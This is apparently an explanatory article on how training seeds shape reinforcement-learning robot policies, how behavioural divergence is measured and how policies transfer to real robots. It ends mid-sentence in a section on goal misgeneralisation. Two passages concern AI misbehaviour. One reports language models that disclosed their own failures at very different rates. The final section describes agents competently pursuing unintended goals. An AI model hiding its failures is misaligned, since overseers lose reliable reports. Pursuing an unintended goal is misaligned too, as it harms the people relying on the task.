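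A language model's reward can also depend on its own habits. In self-consistency training, an answer earns reward for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, whether or not it is right. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows that with two possible answers and groups of three samples, the plain policy gradient changes the preference for one answer by an average of p(1 − p)(2p − 1) per step, where p is that answer's probability. The average change is zero at p = 0.5, and otherwise it favors the answer that is already more likely. In a related model, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that almost every training path ends in one of several stable states. A robot's reward doesn't normally depend on how often it has used a method, so its lock-in should be weaker, but skill that improves with use has a similar effect.

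It is less clear how early the outcome becomes fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to neural networks during otherwise identical training. Changes near the start reliably led the networks to different solutions, but the effect weakened quickly as training went on. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning runs can diverge later, as language models that continued training from the same point partway through could still develop different ways of reporting their failures. A random difference early in training may therefore be enough to decide a strategy, but later differences may also change it.

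### Equally good strategies and poor local optima

Suppose that B in the practice example could eventually yield a reward of 3 instead of 2. A run that starts with A may still settle on it, because B yields less until the policy has practised it. The run has then reached a poor local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve even though a very different policy would do better. Its strategy differs from those of other runs but also scores worse, so it lies outside the near-optimal set. More exploration or longer training might fix this. If two strategies were equally good, neither change would push a run from one to the other.

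Some algorithms settle on an action too quickly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines a committal rate, which measures how fast an algorithm commits to an action when it keeps sampling that action. It proves that an algorithm must commit slowly to inferior actions to be certain of eventually finding the best one. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales its steps, can fail this condition when it learns from its own samples, and it then has some chance of never finding the best action.

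The starting point can matter as much as the sampling. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) used Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate but can also settle into a safer, less rewarding pattern that is just as self-sustaining. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from only 27.0% of the 441 starting points on a grid. Two learners that affect each other pose a different problem from a single robot, but the result shows that most runs can end in a stable outcome that is clearly worse.

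The best-known evidence linking seeds to local optima in simulated robots comes from *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018). The policy is a table of numbers instead of a neural network, and multiplying the robot's observations by the table gives its actions. Instead of using policy gradients, the program makes random changes to the table at each iteration, tries each change and its opposite in the simulator, and moves the table towards the changes that produced more reward. The method was fast enough for the researchers to train with 100 seeds on each of six walking, hopping and swimming tasks.

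A program that learned by trying random changes to a table of numbers succeeded with about 70% of seeds on every task except Walker2d, a two-legged walker, where it succeeded with only about 20%. On the Humanoid task, which rewards a simulated human figure for moving forward, some policies hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion. Every run began with a table of zeros, so differences in initial weights can't explain the different gaits, which must have come from the random changes the program tried and from chance events in the simulator.

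These gaits may not have been equally good solutions. They appeared with the seeds that trained more slowly. Mania and colleagues explain that some slow seeds eventually reach a high reward if training continues, while others lead to locally optimal behaviour. They do not say how many of these gaits came from each group or how often each gait occurred. The study is strong evidence that a seed can change how a simulated body moves, but weaker evidence that the different movements earn the same return.

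One local optimum in the study, standing still, had an obvious cause. The standard Humanoid reward includes 5 points for every step on which the figure has not fallen. A figure that stands still for 1,000 steps collects nearly 5,000 points, while one that tries to walk risks falling early and losing the rest of the bonus. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training to keep the method from finding policies that stood still. A designer can fix this kind of fault by changing the reward, but when two good gaits score equally well, the reward has no such error to fix.

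### Which source of randomness matters most?

In the Breakout experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, runs diverged when only the initial weights varied. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained simulated robots from camera images on five tasks with especially variable results, making ten pairs of runs for each task. The two runs in a pair had the same initial weights and the same first batch of experience, but everything else varied. The correlation between paired runs' scores was close to zero, whereas paired runs should have scored alike if some initial weights were lucky and others unlucky.

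The two findings are compatible, because other randomness can separate runs even when they start with the same weights. Ten pairs per task would not reveal a small effect. Bjorck and colleagues also compared scores, not strategies, and two robots with the same initial weights might favour the same leg but learn at different speeds.

Bjorck and colleagues traced much of the variation to runs that failed early and never recovered. In those runs, the network's outputs became so large that the robot's actions stuck near their limits, and the gradients that should have corrected them almost vanished. Rescaling one layer was the most effective single fix, and a combination of fixes cut the average standard deviation in scores across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. A large part of the spread therefore came from an avoidable numerical fault. Correcting that fault does not help much when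 several strategies are equally good, because successful runs can still learn different ones.

The sources of variation are easier to measure in other kinds of machine learning, because researchers can hold the data fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models on a fixed text collection, with five models for each condition. Varying either the initial weights or the data order alone produced nearly as much variation as varying both. The standard deviation of the final error measure was 0.0076 when only the weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied and 0.0082 when both did.

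*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in image generators. Varying only the noise added during training reproduced 77% of the full spread in quality scores, while varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% and varying only the data order 51%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so removing one source would reduce the spread by less than its own figure suggests. It therefore makes little sense to divide responsibility for an outcome into separate shares for each source.

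Even small rounding differences can have a large effect in reinforcement learning. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* kept the seed and the total batch size fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch for processing, which alters the rounding of the calculations. Across six such configurations, the rate at which language models solved the tasks, which the reward measured, varied only from 0.327 to 0.463. The rate at which they disclosed their failures, which the reward did not measure, ranged from 0.186 to 0.848.

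*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reached a different result with an agent-training method that first collects a batch of attempts and then trains on it. The researchers collected three batches for each of three settings and trained with eight seeds on each batch. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance in any setting. The choice of batch explained 48% in the hardest setting, and much of the rest came from neither the batch nor the seed. The batch estimate is rough because each setting had only three batches.

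The usual robot-training loop doesn't allow that division, since the seed also shapes the data. The ranking of sources therefore depends on the training method, and no study here ranks them by their effect on a robot's strategy. Patterson and colleagues recommend at least giving the agent and the environment separate seeds. If one global seed controls both, changing the agent's network can use up extra random numbers and so change the robot's starting positions. An experimenter may then mistake the effect of the new positions for an effect of the network.

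## How can one tell that two policies use different strategies?

Return is a sum of rewards, so policies with different strategies can earn the same return. In the pushing task, a fingertip push and a housing push can both score −20. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) notes that different returns do indicate different behavior. But the two policies may still use the same strategy. For example, both may push with the fingertips, one more slowly than the other.

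Simulated robots can move very differently even when their policies score well. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* started three policies from separate training runs in the same state, on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run. The training method performs well on this task, but the cheetah moved differently under each policy within the first 25 steps. It started with a small hop under one policy, walked at first under another, and made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump under the third.

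Watching recordings is a sensible start, but nobody can watch thousands of episodes closely. Researchers therefore measure behavioural divergence, which is how much policies from separate runs differ in their actions or in their trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in each episode. Different measures often give conflicting results.

### Contact records

For a robot that handles objects, the most direct method is to record what touches the object. A physics simulator already calculates contacts, so a program can log which two bodies met, when, and with what force. On a physical robot, this information has to come from touch sensors or video, and the sensors must cover the robot's housing as well as its fingertips.

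The figures in the following table are invented. Five policies, trained with different seeds, attempt the same 100 pushing episodes, and each succeeds in 96.

| Training seed | Successes | Share of contact time, fingertips | Share of contact time, housing | Steps in contact per episode | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 98% | 2% | 18 | 3 N |
| 2 | 96 | 3% | 97% | 17 | 3 N |
| 3 | 96 | 97% | 3% | 4 | 11 N |
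| 4 | 96 | 52% | 48% | 18 | 3 N |
| 5 | 96 | 97% | 3% | 19 | 3 N |

The policy from seed 2 clearly pushes with the housing. The policy from seed 3 uses its fingertips, like those from seeds 1 and 5, but the short contact and high force suggest that it bats the block and lets it slide. Contact shares alone would not have shown this difference. The row for seed 4 is ambiguous, since the policy may use each part in half of the episodes or switch parts during every episode. A breakdown by episode would show which it does.

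Contact records can miss differences between policies because someone has to decide in advance what to log. If the program treats the whole gripper as one body, all five policies appear to use the same part. The log also leaves out differences that involve no contact, such as the route to the block. Simulators usually calculate physics in shorter time steps than the agent acts in, so a program that logs contacts only when the agent acts can miss a brief knock.

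### Divergence between actions

A more general method, which needs no list of body parts, is to put two policies in the same state and compare what each would do. *RevengeBench* (2026), which scores attempts to reconstruct game-playing policies from their behaviour, compares actions in two ways. Actions that are separate options with no natural order, such as directions in a snake game, either match or don't. When actions are quantities, such as turn rates, the score depends on how far apart they are. A gripper's movements are quantities, so a graded score suits them better.

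*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses such comparisons to measure the consistency of a whole training algorithm. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the algorithm, let $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ be policies from two independent runs, and let $D$ be a measure of the difference between two probability distributions over actions. The measure is

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_j \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]\right]$$

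Here μ is the distribution of states that the algorithm's policies visit, averaged over runs. In practice, the researchers trained ten policies with different seeds, pooled the states from their test episodes, and compared every pair of policies in all the pooled states. A low value means that policies from separate runs choose similar actions.

The measured difference between two policies depends on the states in which they are compared. Two policies may respond very differently to a situation that neither ever reaches, and counting it would exaggerate how differently they behave in use. Comparing them on states they visit avoids this. The states a policy visits are also part of its behaviour, because a hopping gait and a walking gait put the body in different positions. But each algorithm is then measured on its own pool of states, so the values for two algorithms do not refer to the same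 situations. And if every training block was 6 cm tall, a pool from ordinary test episodes contains no 3 cm blocks, so it cannot show whether the policies would handle them differently.

The measure makes sense only alongside return, because an algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would have $D = 0$ in every state and score perfectly.

For $D$, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over both directions. Their policies draw each component of an action from a bell curve. If two curves have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

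$$\frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A gap of 0.2 between the means gives a divergence of 2 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.08 when σ is 0.5. Policies can therefore look more alike just by acting more randomly. To check for this, the researchers also ran the policies for 100 steps at a time and added up the distances between their actions.

These calculations need the policy's action probabilities. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that getting them requires either access to the model or extensive logs from which to estimate them.

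### Different actions, similar behaviour

Policies can take different actions and still behave similarly. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of the policies move along the diagonal, and another follows the edge. People would call the two diagonal routes similar, but they do not count as similar under measures based on actions.

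| Measure, from Fu and colleagues | Two diagonal routes | A diagonal route and the edge route |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Small difference | Large difference |
| KL divergence between actions | Infinite | Infinite |
| Earth mover's distance between actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Earth mover's distance between states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The KL divergence is infinite whenever one policy takes an action that the other would never take, so it can't separate the two cases. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. It ranks the pairs of policies in the wrong order when applied to actions, but its ranking matches human judgement when applied to positions on the grid.

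Fu and colleagues also give an example from simulated football. A player who stands at the back and takes no part in the attack can act randomly without affecting play, but an action-based measure will still show a large difference between teams. A gripper that twitches before it approaches the block would cause the same problem in the pushing task.

Comparing the states that two policies visit only partly shows whether their strategies differ. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* uses a simple comparison as a baseline: it adds up the absolute differences between the policies' visiting frequencies and halves the total. The result is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if the policies share no states. A result of 1 is therefore the same whether the policies pass a centimetre apart or on opposite sides of the table. Fu and colleagues recommend measures that include the distance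 between states for this reason. These measures still require a definition of distance. If the state includes velocities, large velocity values can outweigh a 6 cm difference in the gripper's position.

Coarse descriptions can make policies look more similar than they are. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight policies with separate seeds on each of two standard control tasks. A program divided every measurement into four ranges and described each policy by rules that linked a combination of ranges to an action. The rule sets of two policies overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical sets. But the policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of fresh states, a rate Liu could not distinguish from chance. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, another comparison of the rule sets gave an agreement of 0.999, which Liu attributes to the coarse ranges.

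This is a single-author preprint on two simple tasks. The low agreement does not prove that the strategies differed. A cart has to move left and right repeatedly to keep a pole upright, so two policies can push it at different moments and still balance the pole in much the same way.

### Following two policies from the same state

Whether a different action matters depends on what happens next. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that finds states where two agents choose differently and follows both from there. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At each step, the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on for several steps. It then restores the state and continues with the Leader until the agents disagree again. Afterwards the agents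 swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.

This produces far too many disagreements for anyone to watch, so the program ranks them. Each agent has its own estimate of how much reward it can expect from a state. The program rescales these estimates and adds the two agents' values to get a combined value $V$. If $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the same number of steps, the importance of the disagreement is

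$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Viewers then watch video clips of the five most important disagreements. Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw these clips chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw a separate summary of each agent. One of the separate summaries showed the best agent leaping between logs, which viewers mistook for indecision. In a second study, with 45 people and simulated drivers, the clips gave a clear advantage in only one comparison. The agents in both studies differed in their training time, vision or reward, so the results don't show how well people can spot differences between agents trained with different seeds.

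The ranking is poorly suited to finding differences between equally good strategies. If one policy pushes the block to the target with its fingertips and another with its housing, they end in states of similar value, so the disagreement's importance is close to zero and the clips will probably leave it out. Amitai and Amir intended the ranking to ignore such disagreements, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right.

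Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the disagreements to which this ranking gives little weight. They attribute a disagreement to preference rather than ability if both agents strongly favour their own action, value the starting state about equally, and value the states they each reach about equally. In their example, a car that has to merge into an occupied lane can slow down and merge behind the other car, or speed up and merge in front. They wanted to explain policies trained with different rewards, but the same criteria could pick out strategies that differ by seed.

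*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adds the condition that two policies diverge in a state only if they are likely to choose different actions and those actions are likely to lead to different next states. This would exclude many small differences in action that have no effect.

These methods suit games better than robots. When movements are continuous, two networks almost never output exactly the same numbers, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement unless the user sets a tolerance. DISAGREEMENTS and the preference filter need estimates of the value of each action, which not every training method learns. A physical robot also cannot return to exactly the same state.

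### Changing one feature

Two policies can choose the same actions in every ordinary state for different reasons. When a robot pushes a block, one policy may steer by the block's position and another by the gripper's, and their actions match while the gripper stays directly behind the block. An intervention can distinguish them by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. If someone moves the block 2 cm sideways, the policy that follows the block corrects its course and the other keeps going straight.

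*Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this idea to training procedures. A procedure has high interventional robustness if the agents it produces take very similar actions after an intervention, despite incidental differences in their training, such as the order of the data or the exploratory actions. The researchers tested eight algorithms on three Atari games, across dozens of interventions and game states.

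Robustness depended on the algorithm and the amount of training. Agents that played well did not necessarily respond alike. As with behavioural consistency, agents can respond alike without having learned anything useful.

On a robot, comparing actions after an intervention may not be enough. If the 3 cm block replaces the 6 cm cube in the constructed example, a policy that pushes with the housing might move the gripper exactly as before, but the housing would pass over the block. Recording contacts and success as well as actions would reveal the difference. The choice of intervention also matters, because both strategies would still work on a 5 cm block.

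### Grouping trajectories

Comparing policies in pairs becomes unwieldy with many runs, since 50 policies make 1,225 pairs. Researchers can instead group similar trajectories by clustering and check whether the groups match the training seeds.

*Learning from the Test* (2026) clustered the trajectories of individual agents using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to find their best match. A slow push and a fast push along the same path therefore count as similar. The clustering starts with each trajectory in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. A threshold sets how different two trajectories can be and still belong together.

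This gave three or four groups in MountainCar, a task with few variables where a car must get up a hill. It gave hundreds in the two-legged Walker2D task, even at the loosest of three thresholds. All the trajectories began in states that had exposed faults in the agent, so they may not be typical. Still, hundreds of groups are too many for each to be a separate strategy in the ordinary sense.

In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) group trajectories by the policy that probably produced them. Their first algorithm, PG-Kmeans, starts with random groups and trains one policy to imitate each group. It then moves each trajectory to the group whose imitator was most likely to take the trajectory's actions, and repeats both steps until no trajectory moves, which took at most 20 rounds in their experiments. The basic version was unstable,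 so they made several attempts and kept the one with the best fit. Their second algorithm, CAAE, compresses each trajectory into a short code and pulls the codes towards learned centres.

Several groupings can be equally valid. Suppose trajectories B and C take different actions in the same state. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state could not have produced both, so they belong in separate groups. If trajectory A shares no states with either, it can join B or C. Nothing in the data shows which is right, although Hu and colleagues found meaningful groups in practice.

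In a study of seeds, the researchers already know which run produced each trajectory. They want to know whether the groups match the runs. Hu and colleagues compare groups with known sources using normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, L) = \frac{2\, I(C, L)}{H(C) + H(L)}$$

$C$ is the grouping, $L$ is the true source of each trajectory, $I$ is the information they share, and $H$ measures how varied each one is. The result is 0 if the groups are unrelated to the source and 1 if they match it exactly. When several runs share a strategy, even a perfect sorting by strategy scores below 1, because knowing the strategy does not identify the run. For example, if three of five runs always push with the fingertips, the other two always push with the housing, and each run supplies the same number of trajectories, a perfect sorting scores 0.59.

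Work on language models has produced two other ways to define a strategy. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) clusters a model's internal representations of its solutions. The researchers then read typical solutions and used their own judgement to merge clusters that followed the same general procedure. This left seven candidate strategies, five of which passed a further test of behaviour.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) assigns two trajectories to the same strategy if rewarding one also makes the other more likely, and if training on other trajectories affects both similarly. For a robot, pushing with the fingertip and pushing with the housing would be different strategies if practising one did not help with the other. However, these effects depend on the network's current weights, so two runs might group the same trajectories differently.

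### Small differences that grow

In some tasks, tiny differences grow until any two trajectories look unrelated. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested one trained policy on a simulated walker, with no randomness in the policy or the simulator. They changed only the starting angle of the walker's torso, by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. After 50 steps the trajectories had separated significantly, and the total reward also varied.

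They measured this growth with the Lyapunov exponent λ. A small initial difference $\delta_0$ grows or shrinks roughly as

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

If the exponent λ were 0.1 per step, for example, a difference of 0.0001 between two trajectories would grow to 0.01 after 46 steps and 0.1 after 69. If λ is negative, the trajectories converge. Young and Pugeault trained policies with three algorithms, using three seeds for each. The exponent was positive for all three algorithms on every walker and cheetah task. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole, two of the algorithms had negative exponents. With a controller that did nothing, the exponent was zero, so the instability came from the trained policies and not from the bodies alone.

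The distance between the walker's trajectories stayed limited because the motion stayed within a bounded region. Two walkers with the same gait can be far apart at a given time step because one is lifting its left leg while the other is lifting its right. This may partly explain the hundreds of groups in Walker2D.

As a baseline for comparing two policies, researchers can run one policy twice from almost identical starting states and measure how far the two trajectories diverge. The distance between trajectories from different policies suggests different strategies only if it is clearly larger than this baseline. Summaries that ignore exact timing, such as stride length or the share of time each foot touches the ground, should be less sensitive to small differences in the starting state.

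Small differences in action can also matter on their own. In the earlier example with a 4.2 cm cube, the housing misses the cube if the arm is 3 mm too high. Those 3 mm would add almost nothing to an average distance between actions.

### Mirror images and mixtures

Suppose one policy pushes with the left side of the housing and another with the right, and their movements are otherwise mirror images. Their sideways actions have opposite signs, so measures based on actions or positions report a large difference. A contact record that lists only "housing" reports none. One remedy is to compare the policies twice, once as they are and once after reflecting one of them, and keep the smaller value:

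$$D_{\text{mirror}}(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \min\{D(\pi_i, \pi_j),\; D(\pi_i, \pi_j^{M})\}$$

Here $\pi_j^{M}$ is policy $\pi_j$ with left and right exchanged in both its observations and its actions. Treating mirrored policies as the same strategy is reasonable only if the exchange makes no difference to the task. If a robot arm reaches further on one side, or a cable or wall gets in the way on one side, the two policies can fail under different conditions, and it is safer to count their strategies as different.

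Policies that use more than one strategy can have identical overall contact shares even though they use different parts from the same starting position. For example, two policies might each push with their fingertips in half of the episodes, but one does so when the block starts on the left and the other when it starts on the right. Testing both policies from the same starting positions and reporting the contacts for each position reveals the difference.

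A policy may also choose between strategies at random. Executing it twice from the same position can then give the impression of two different policies, while a comparison of action probabilities correctly shows no difference. To distinguish this randomness from an effect of the training seed, researchers have to execute each policy several times from each position and compare how often it uses each strategy. DISAGREEMENTS would miss the randomness because it makes both agents always take the action they rate highest.

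## Do policies with equal training scores hold up equally when conditions change?

Policies with equal training scores often perform differently when conditions change. On one three-fingered robot, three policies scored within about 4% of their average in simulation, but on real hardware the worst accumulated 27% more error than the best. In a study where every run learned from the same recorded data, the differences between seeds were much smaller. In the largest experiment, with more than 1,000 simulated agents, changing the seed could lead equally capable agents to different goals.

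It is harder to show that strategy causes such differences. Two policies that push a block with the fingertips can still differ in how hard they press or how well they correct mistakes. To separate the effect of strategy from these other differences, researchers would need the strategy and the result for every seed, but none of the robot studies reports both.

### A peg-insertion strategy that fails on the real robot

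The most direct evidence linking seed, strategy and sim-to-real transfer comes from Yin and colleagues, whose drawer-flipping policy appeared earlier. Their training method, OmniReset, starts episodes in many situations, such as with the gripper far from the object, touching it, or holding it in the air. One of their tasks was to put a peg into a hole.

With some seeds, the policy turned the peg by dropping it and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on the real robot, because it needs precise timing and a gripper that moves exactly as expected. The policy chose a new movement only ten times a second. A peg takes about a tenth of a second to fall 5 cm, so a bad drop could be over before the policy reacted. The simulated gripper was also simpler than the real one. Its joints moved together rigidly, and it responded to only two commands, open and close. A policy that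 keeps hold of the peg should depend less on timing and on exactly how the gripper moves.

Yin and colleagues tried to screen out such policies before using the robot. They trained several policies with different seeds, tested each in simulation with random errors added to its actions, and chose the one that succeeded most often. The errors imitate an arm that doesn't move exactly as commanded. A strategy that works only when every movement is accurate should fail this test more often than one that tolerates some inaccuracy.

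The test can reveal only weaknesses that movement errors expose. In the earlier constructed example, the policy that pushes 6 cm cubes with the gripper's housing would pass because errors of a few millimetres hardly affect it, but it would still fail on a 3 cm block.

According to Yin and colleagues, success under noise "correlates well" with real-world performance. They don't report a correlation coefficient, the noise level or the number of seeds, so it's unclear how strong the correlation is or how many policies it is based on. Their real-world trials test the finished system and don't compare seeds. The original policies read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, which a real robot can't do, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate each chosen policy from camera images.

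| Task | Original policy, simulation | Camera policy, simulation | Camera policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% (35 of 41) |
| Screw in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% (31 of 55) |
| Insert a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% (8 of 52) |

The last two columns follow different rules. On the real robot, an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, and a safety routine opened the gripper whenever the arm had been stuck for two seconds. These lenient rules may explain why the peg policy did better in reality than in simulation, but they can't explain the drop from 84% to 15% for the drawer. Yin and colleagues attribute that drop at least partly to small errors in controlling the arm, because flipping a drawer is very sensitive to them. This supports the idea that some strategies transfer worse than others, although the tasks also differ in many other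 ways.

The chosen peg policy succeeded in 35 of its 41 attempts, but only 9 of those successes came on the first try. In the other 26, the policy had to grasp or insert the peg again, so letting go of the peg did not by itself make a policy unreliable. A policy that can recover from an accidental drop is preferable to one that needs a well-timed drop to do the task at all.

### Near-equal scores, different results on the robot

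In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, Wang, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2022) report results for separate seeds. They trained a three-fingered robot called TriFinger in simulation to carry a cube to a series of positions, some of them in the air. The score is the negative of the cube's distance from its current goal, summed over the trial, so scores closer to zero are better.

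Different training runs produced different strategies. Some policies pinched the cube between two fingertips and supported it with the third, while others cradled it with the robot's three forearms. This resembles the earlier example of pushing with the fingertips or the housing, although the paper does not say whether only the seed differed between these runs.

The best pinching policy scored −6,198 in simulation and the best cradling policy −6,349, a difference of about 2%. On the real robot they scored −11,489 and −14,207, so the cradling policy accumulated 24% more error. Each score is an average of ten trials, which varied so much that the real-world difference is only about twice its standard error and could still be due to chance. The comparison also includes only one policy of each kind, so another pinching policy might have done worse than this cradling policy.

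Wang and colleagues then compared three seeds. They trained each policy in an unchanging simulator, tested it, and then continued its training with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics or appearance so that the policy must cope with a range of conditions. They varied properties such as friction and the cube's mass and width, and added noise to the policy's observations and actions. Each policy's real-world score is the average of 45 trials, 15 on each of three robots of the same design.

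| Seed | Simulation, before randomisation | Real robots, before randomisation | Simulation, after randomisation | Real robots, after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5,447 | −11,129 | −5,825 | −8,922 |
| 123 | −6,376 | −9,417 | −6,253 | −7,030 |
| 200 | −7,277 | −15,045 | −6,147 | −8,535 |

Before randomisation, the policy from seed 0 was the best in simulation but only second best on the real robots. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the simulator, meaning it relied on details that hold only there. Seed 200 was worst in both settings, so the simulated score was still of some use.

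After randomisation, the three policies' scores in simulation were so close that chance could explain their order. On the real robots the order was reversed, so the policy with the best simulated score performed worst. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap there between seeds 0 and 123. The policy from seed 0 averaged between −8,876 and −8,946 on each of the three robots, while the one from seed 123 averaged between −6,789 and −7,159.

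A seed's rank also depended on when training stopped. Seed 200 performed far worse than the others on the real robots before randomisation but overtook seed 0 afterwards. Robustness here was a property of a particular trained policy, and more training could change it.

The paper does not report which strategy each of these three policies used. All three may have pinched the cube and differed only in how firmly they held it. Wang and colleagues noticed that the real cube seemed to slip from the fingers more easily than the simulated one, and that policies sometimes got stuck pressing the cube against the wall of the arena. Either problem could affect two pinching policies differently. The experiment therefore shows that policies with near-equal scores in simulation can perform differently on the real cube, but not that these policies used different strategies.

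### Why seeds sometimes seem to agree

A test that is too hard or too easy can hide differences between seeds. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed, using three methods with three seeds each. One method was domain randomisation, and another applied random forces to the joints in simulation. In their own method, a small neural network disturbed the joints according to what the robot was doing, and this network got new random weights in every episode.

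Under normal conditions, policies trained with the three methods followed speed commands about equally well, and policies from several seeds of each method walked successfully on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor. Cha and colleagues then made the ground soft and rough in simulation and altered the simulated robot's feet. They fitted the real robot with different feet that added 3 kg each, attached extra batteries, and had it walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick.

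| Test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | State-dependent disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated soft, rough ground for 60 seconds | All three seeds fall within 6 seconds | One falls after 12 seconds, one after 52, and one stays up | All three stay up |
| Real gym mat with added weight | All seeds fall | Some succeed, others fall or veer badly | All seeds succeed |

The seeds clearly differed only under the second method. Without that method, the seed would have seemed irrelevant, because all the policies from the first method fell and all those from the third stayed up. The third method's policies may also differ in robustness, but the mat wasn't difficult enough to show it. A test can separate seeds only if it is hard enough that some policies fail but not so hard that they all do.

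These policies probably walked in similar ways, because the reward specified much of the gait, including where each foot should swing, when it should touch the ground, and how evenly the two feet should carry the load. Cha and colleagues did not classify the gaits, but if they were similar, the seeds changed how robust a policy was without changing its basic strategy. Three seeds per method is also a small sample, and the paper does not state how many times each seed's policy attempted the mat, so some of the falls might be bad luck in a single attempt.

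Runs with different seeds may also give similar results because they learned from the same experience. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, without trying anything itself during training. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a real robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The tasks were to reach a position and to slide, lift, or pick up and place a heavy glass lid. The training data consisted of about 3,000 recordings of the arm following hand-written programs, mostly successfully.

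Zhou and colleagues retrained their most important policies with two more seeds, which added 28 policies, and tested each one 12 times. They report that the score changed by less than 1% for about 60% of the new policies, by less than 2% for about 90%, and by 6% at most. One run became numerically unstable and produced no score.

These percentages make the seeds look somewhat more alike than they were, because the published tables compare the original seed's score with the average of all three seeds, including the original. For one policy that slid the lid, this gave a change of 0%, because the original seed scored 0.629 and the other two scored 0.655 and 0.602. Those two differed by about 8% of the average, but with 12 attempts per policy, chance could account for a gap of that size. The study would have missed small differences between seeds, but it should have revealed differences as large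 as those on the TriFinger robots.

This agreement probably arose because the policies couldn't shape their own data. Every run trained on the same recordings of scripted movements, so a small early difference could not grow as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. Distribution shift was also smaller because the recordings came from the same kind of real robot that the researchers used for testing.

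Some policies faced a change of task. They learned from recordings of sliding and lifting, with rewards recalculated for a third task, picking up and placing the lid, which they then had to do on the robot. With one algorithm, the three seeds scored 0.838, 0.847 and 0.843.

Policies that learn from fixed demonstrations can still vary in success with the seed, though, as they did in the ball-grasping experiment described earlier. Zhou and colleagues also compared seeds mainly for the methods that had done best with the original seed, and less successful methods may vary more from seed to seed. Their results are good evidence that changing the seed doesn't always make a robot policy unpredictable, but they don't show that seeds matter little when a policy explores for itself in simulation.

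### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the cases so far, the robot did the intended task badly. Under new conditions, an agent can also keep its skills but use them for an aim other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

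When the housing policy passes over a 3 cm block, it has a capability failure, because it achieves nothing. Goal misgeneralisation could occur if the target was at the far edge of the table in every training episode. A policy might then learn to push blocks to the far edge, wherever the target is. If someone moved the target to the middle, the robot would still push the block skilfully, but past the target to the edge. The training score could not have distinguished this aim from the intended one, because both led to the same place during training.

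Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by asking which kind of explanation fits the agent's behaviour better. Let τ be a trajectory. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it is a device d, which follows a fixed rule without a goal. The probability of the trajectory under each kind of explanation is

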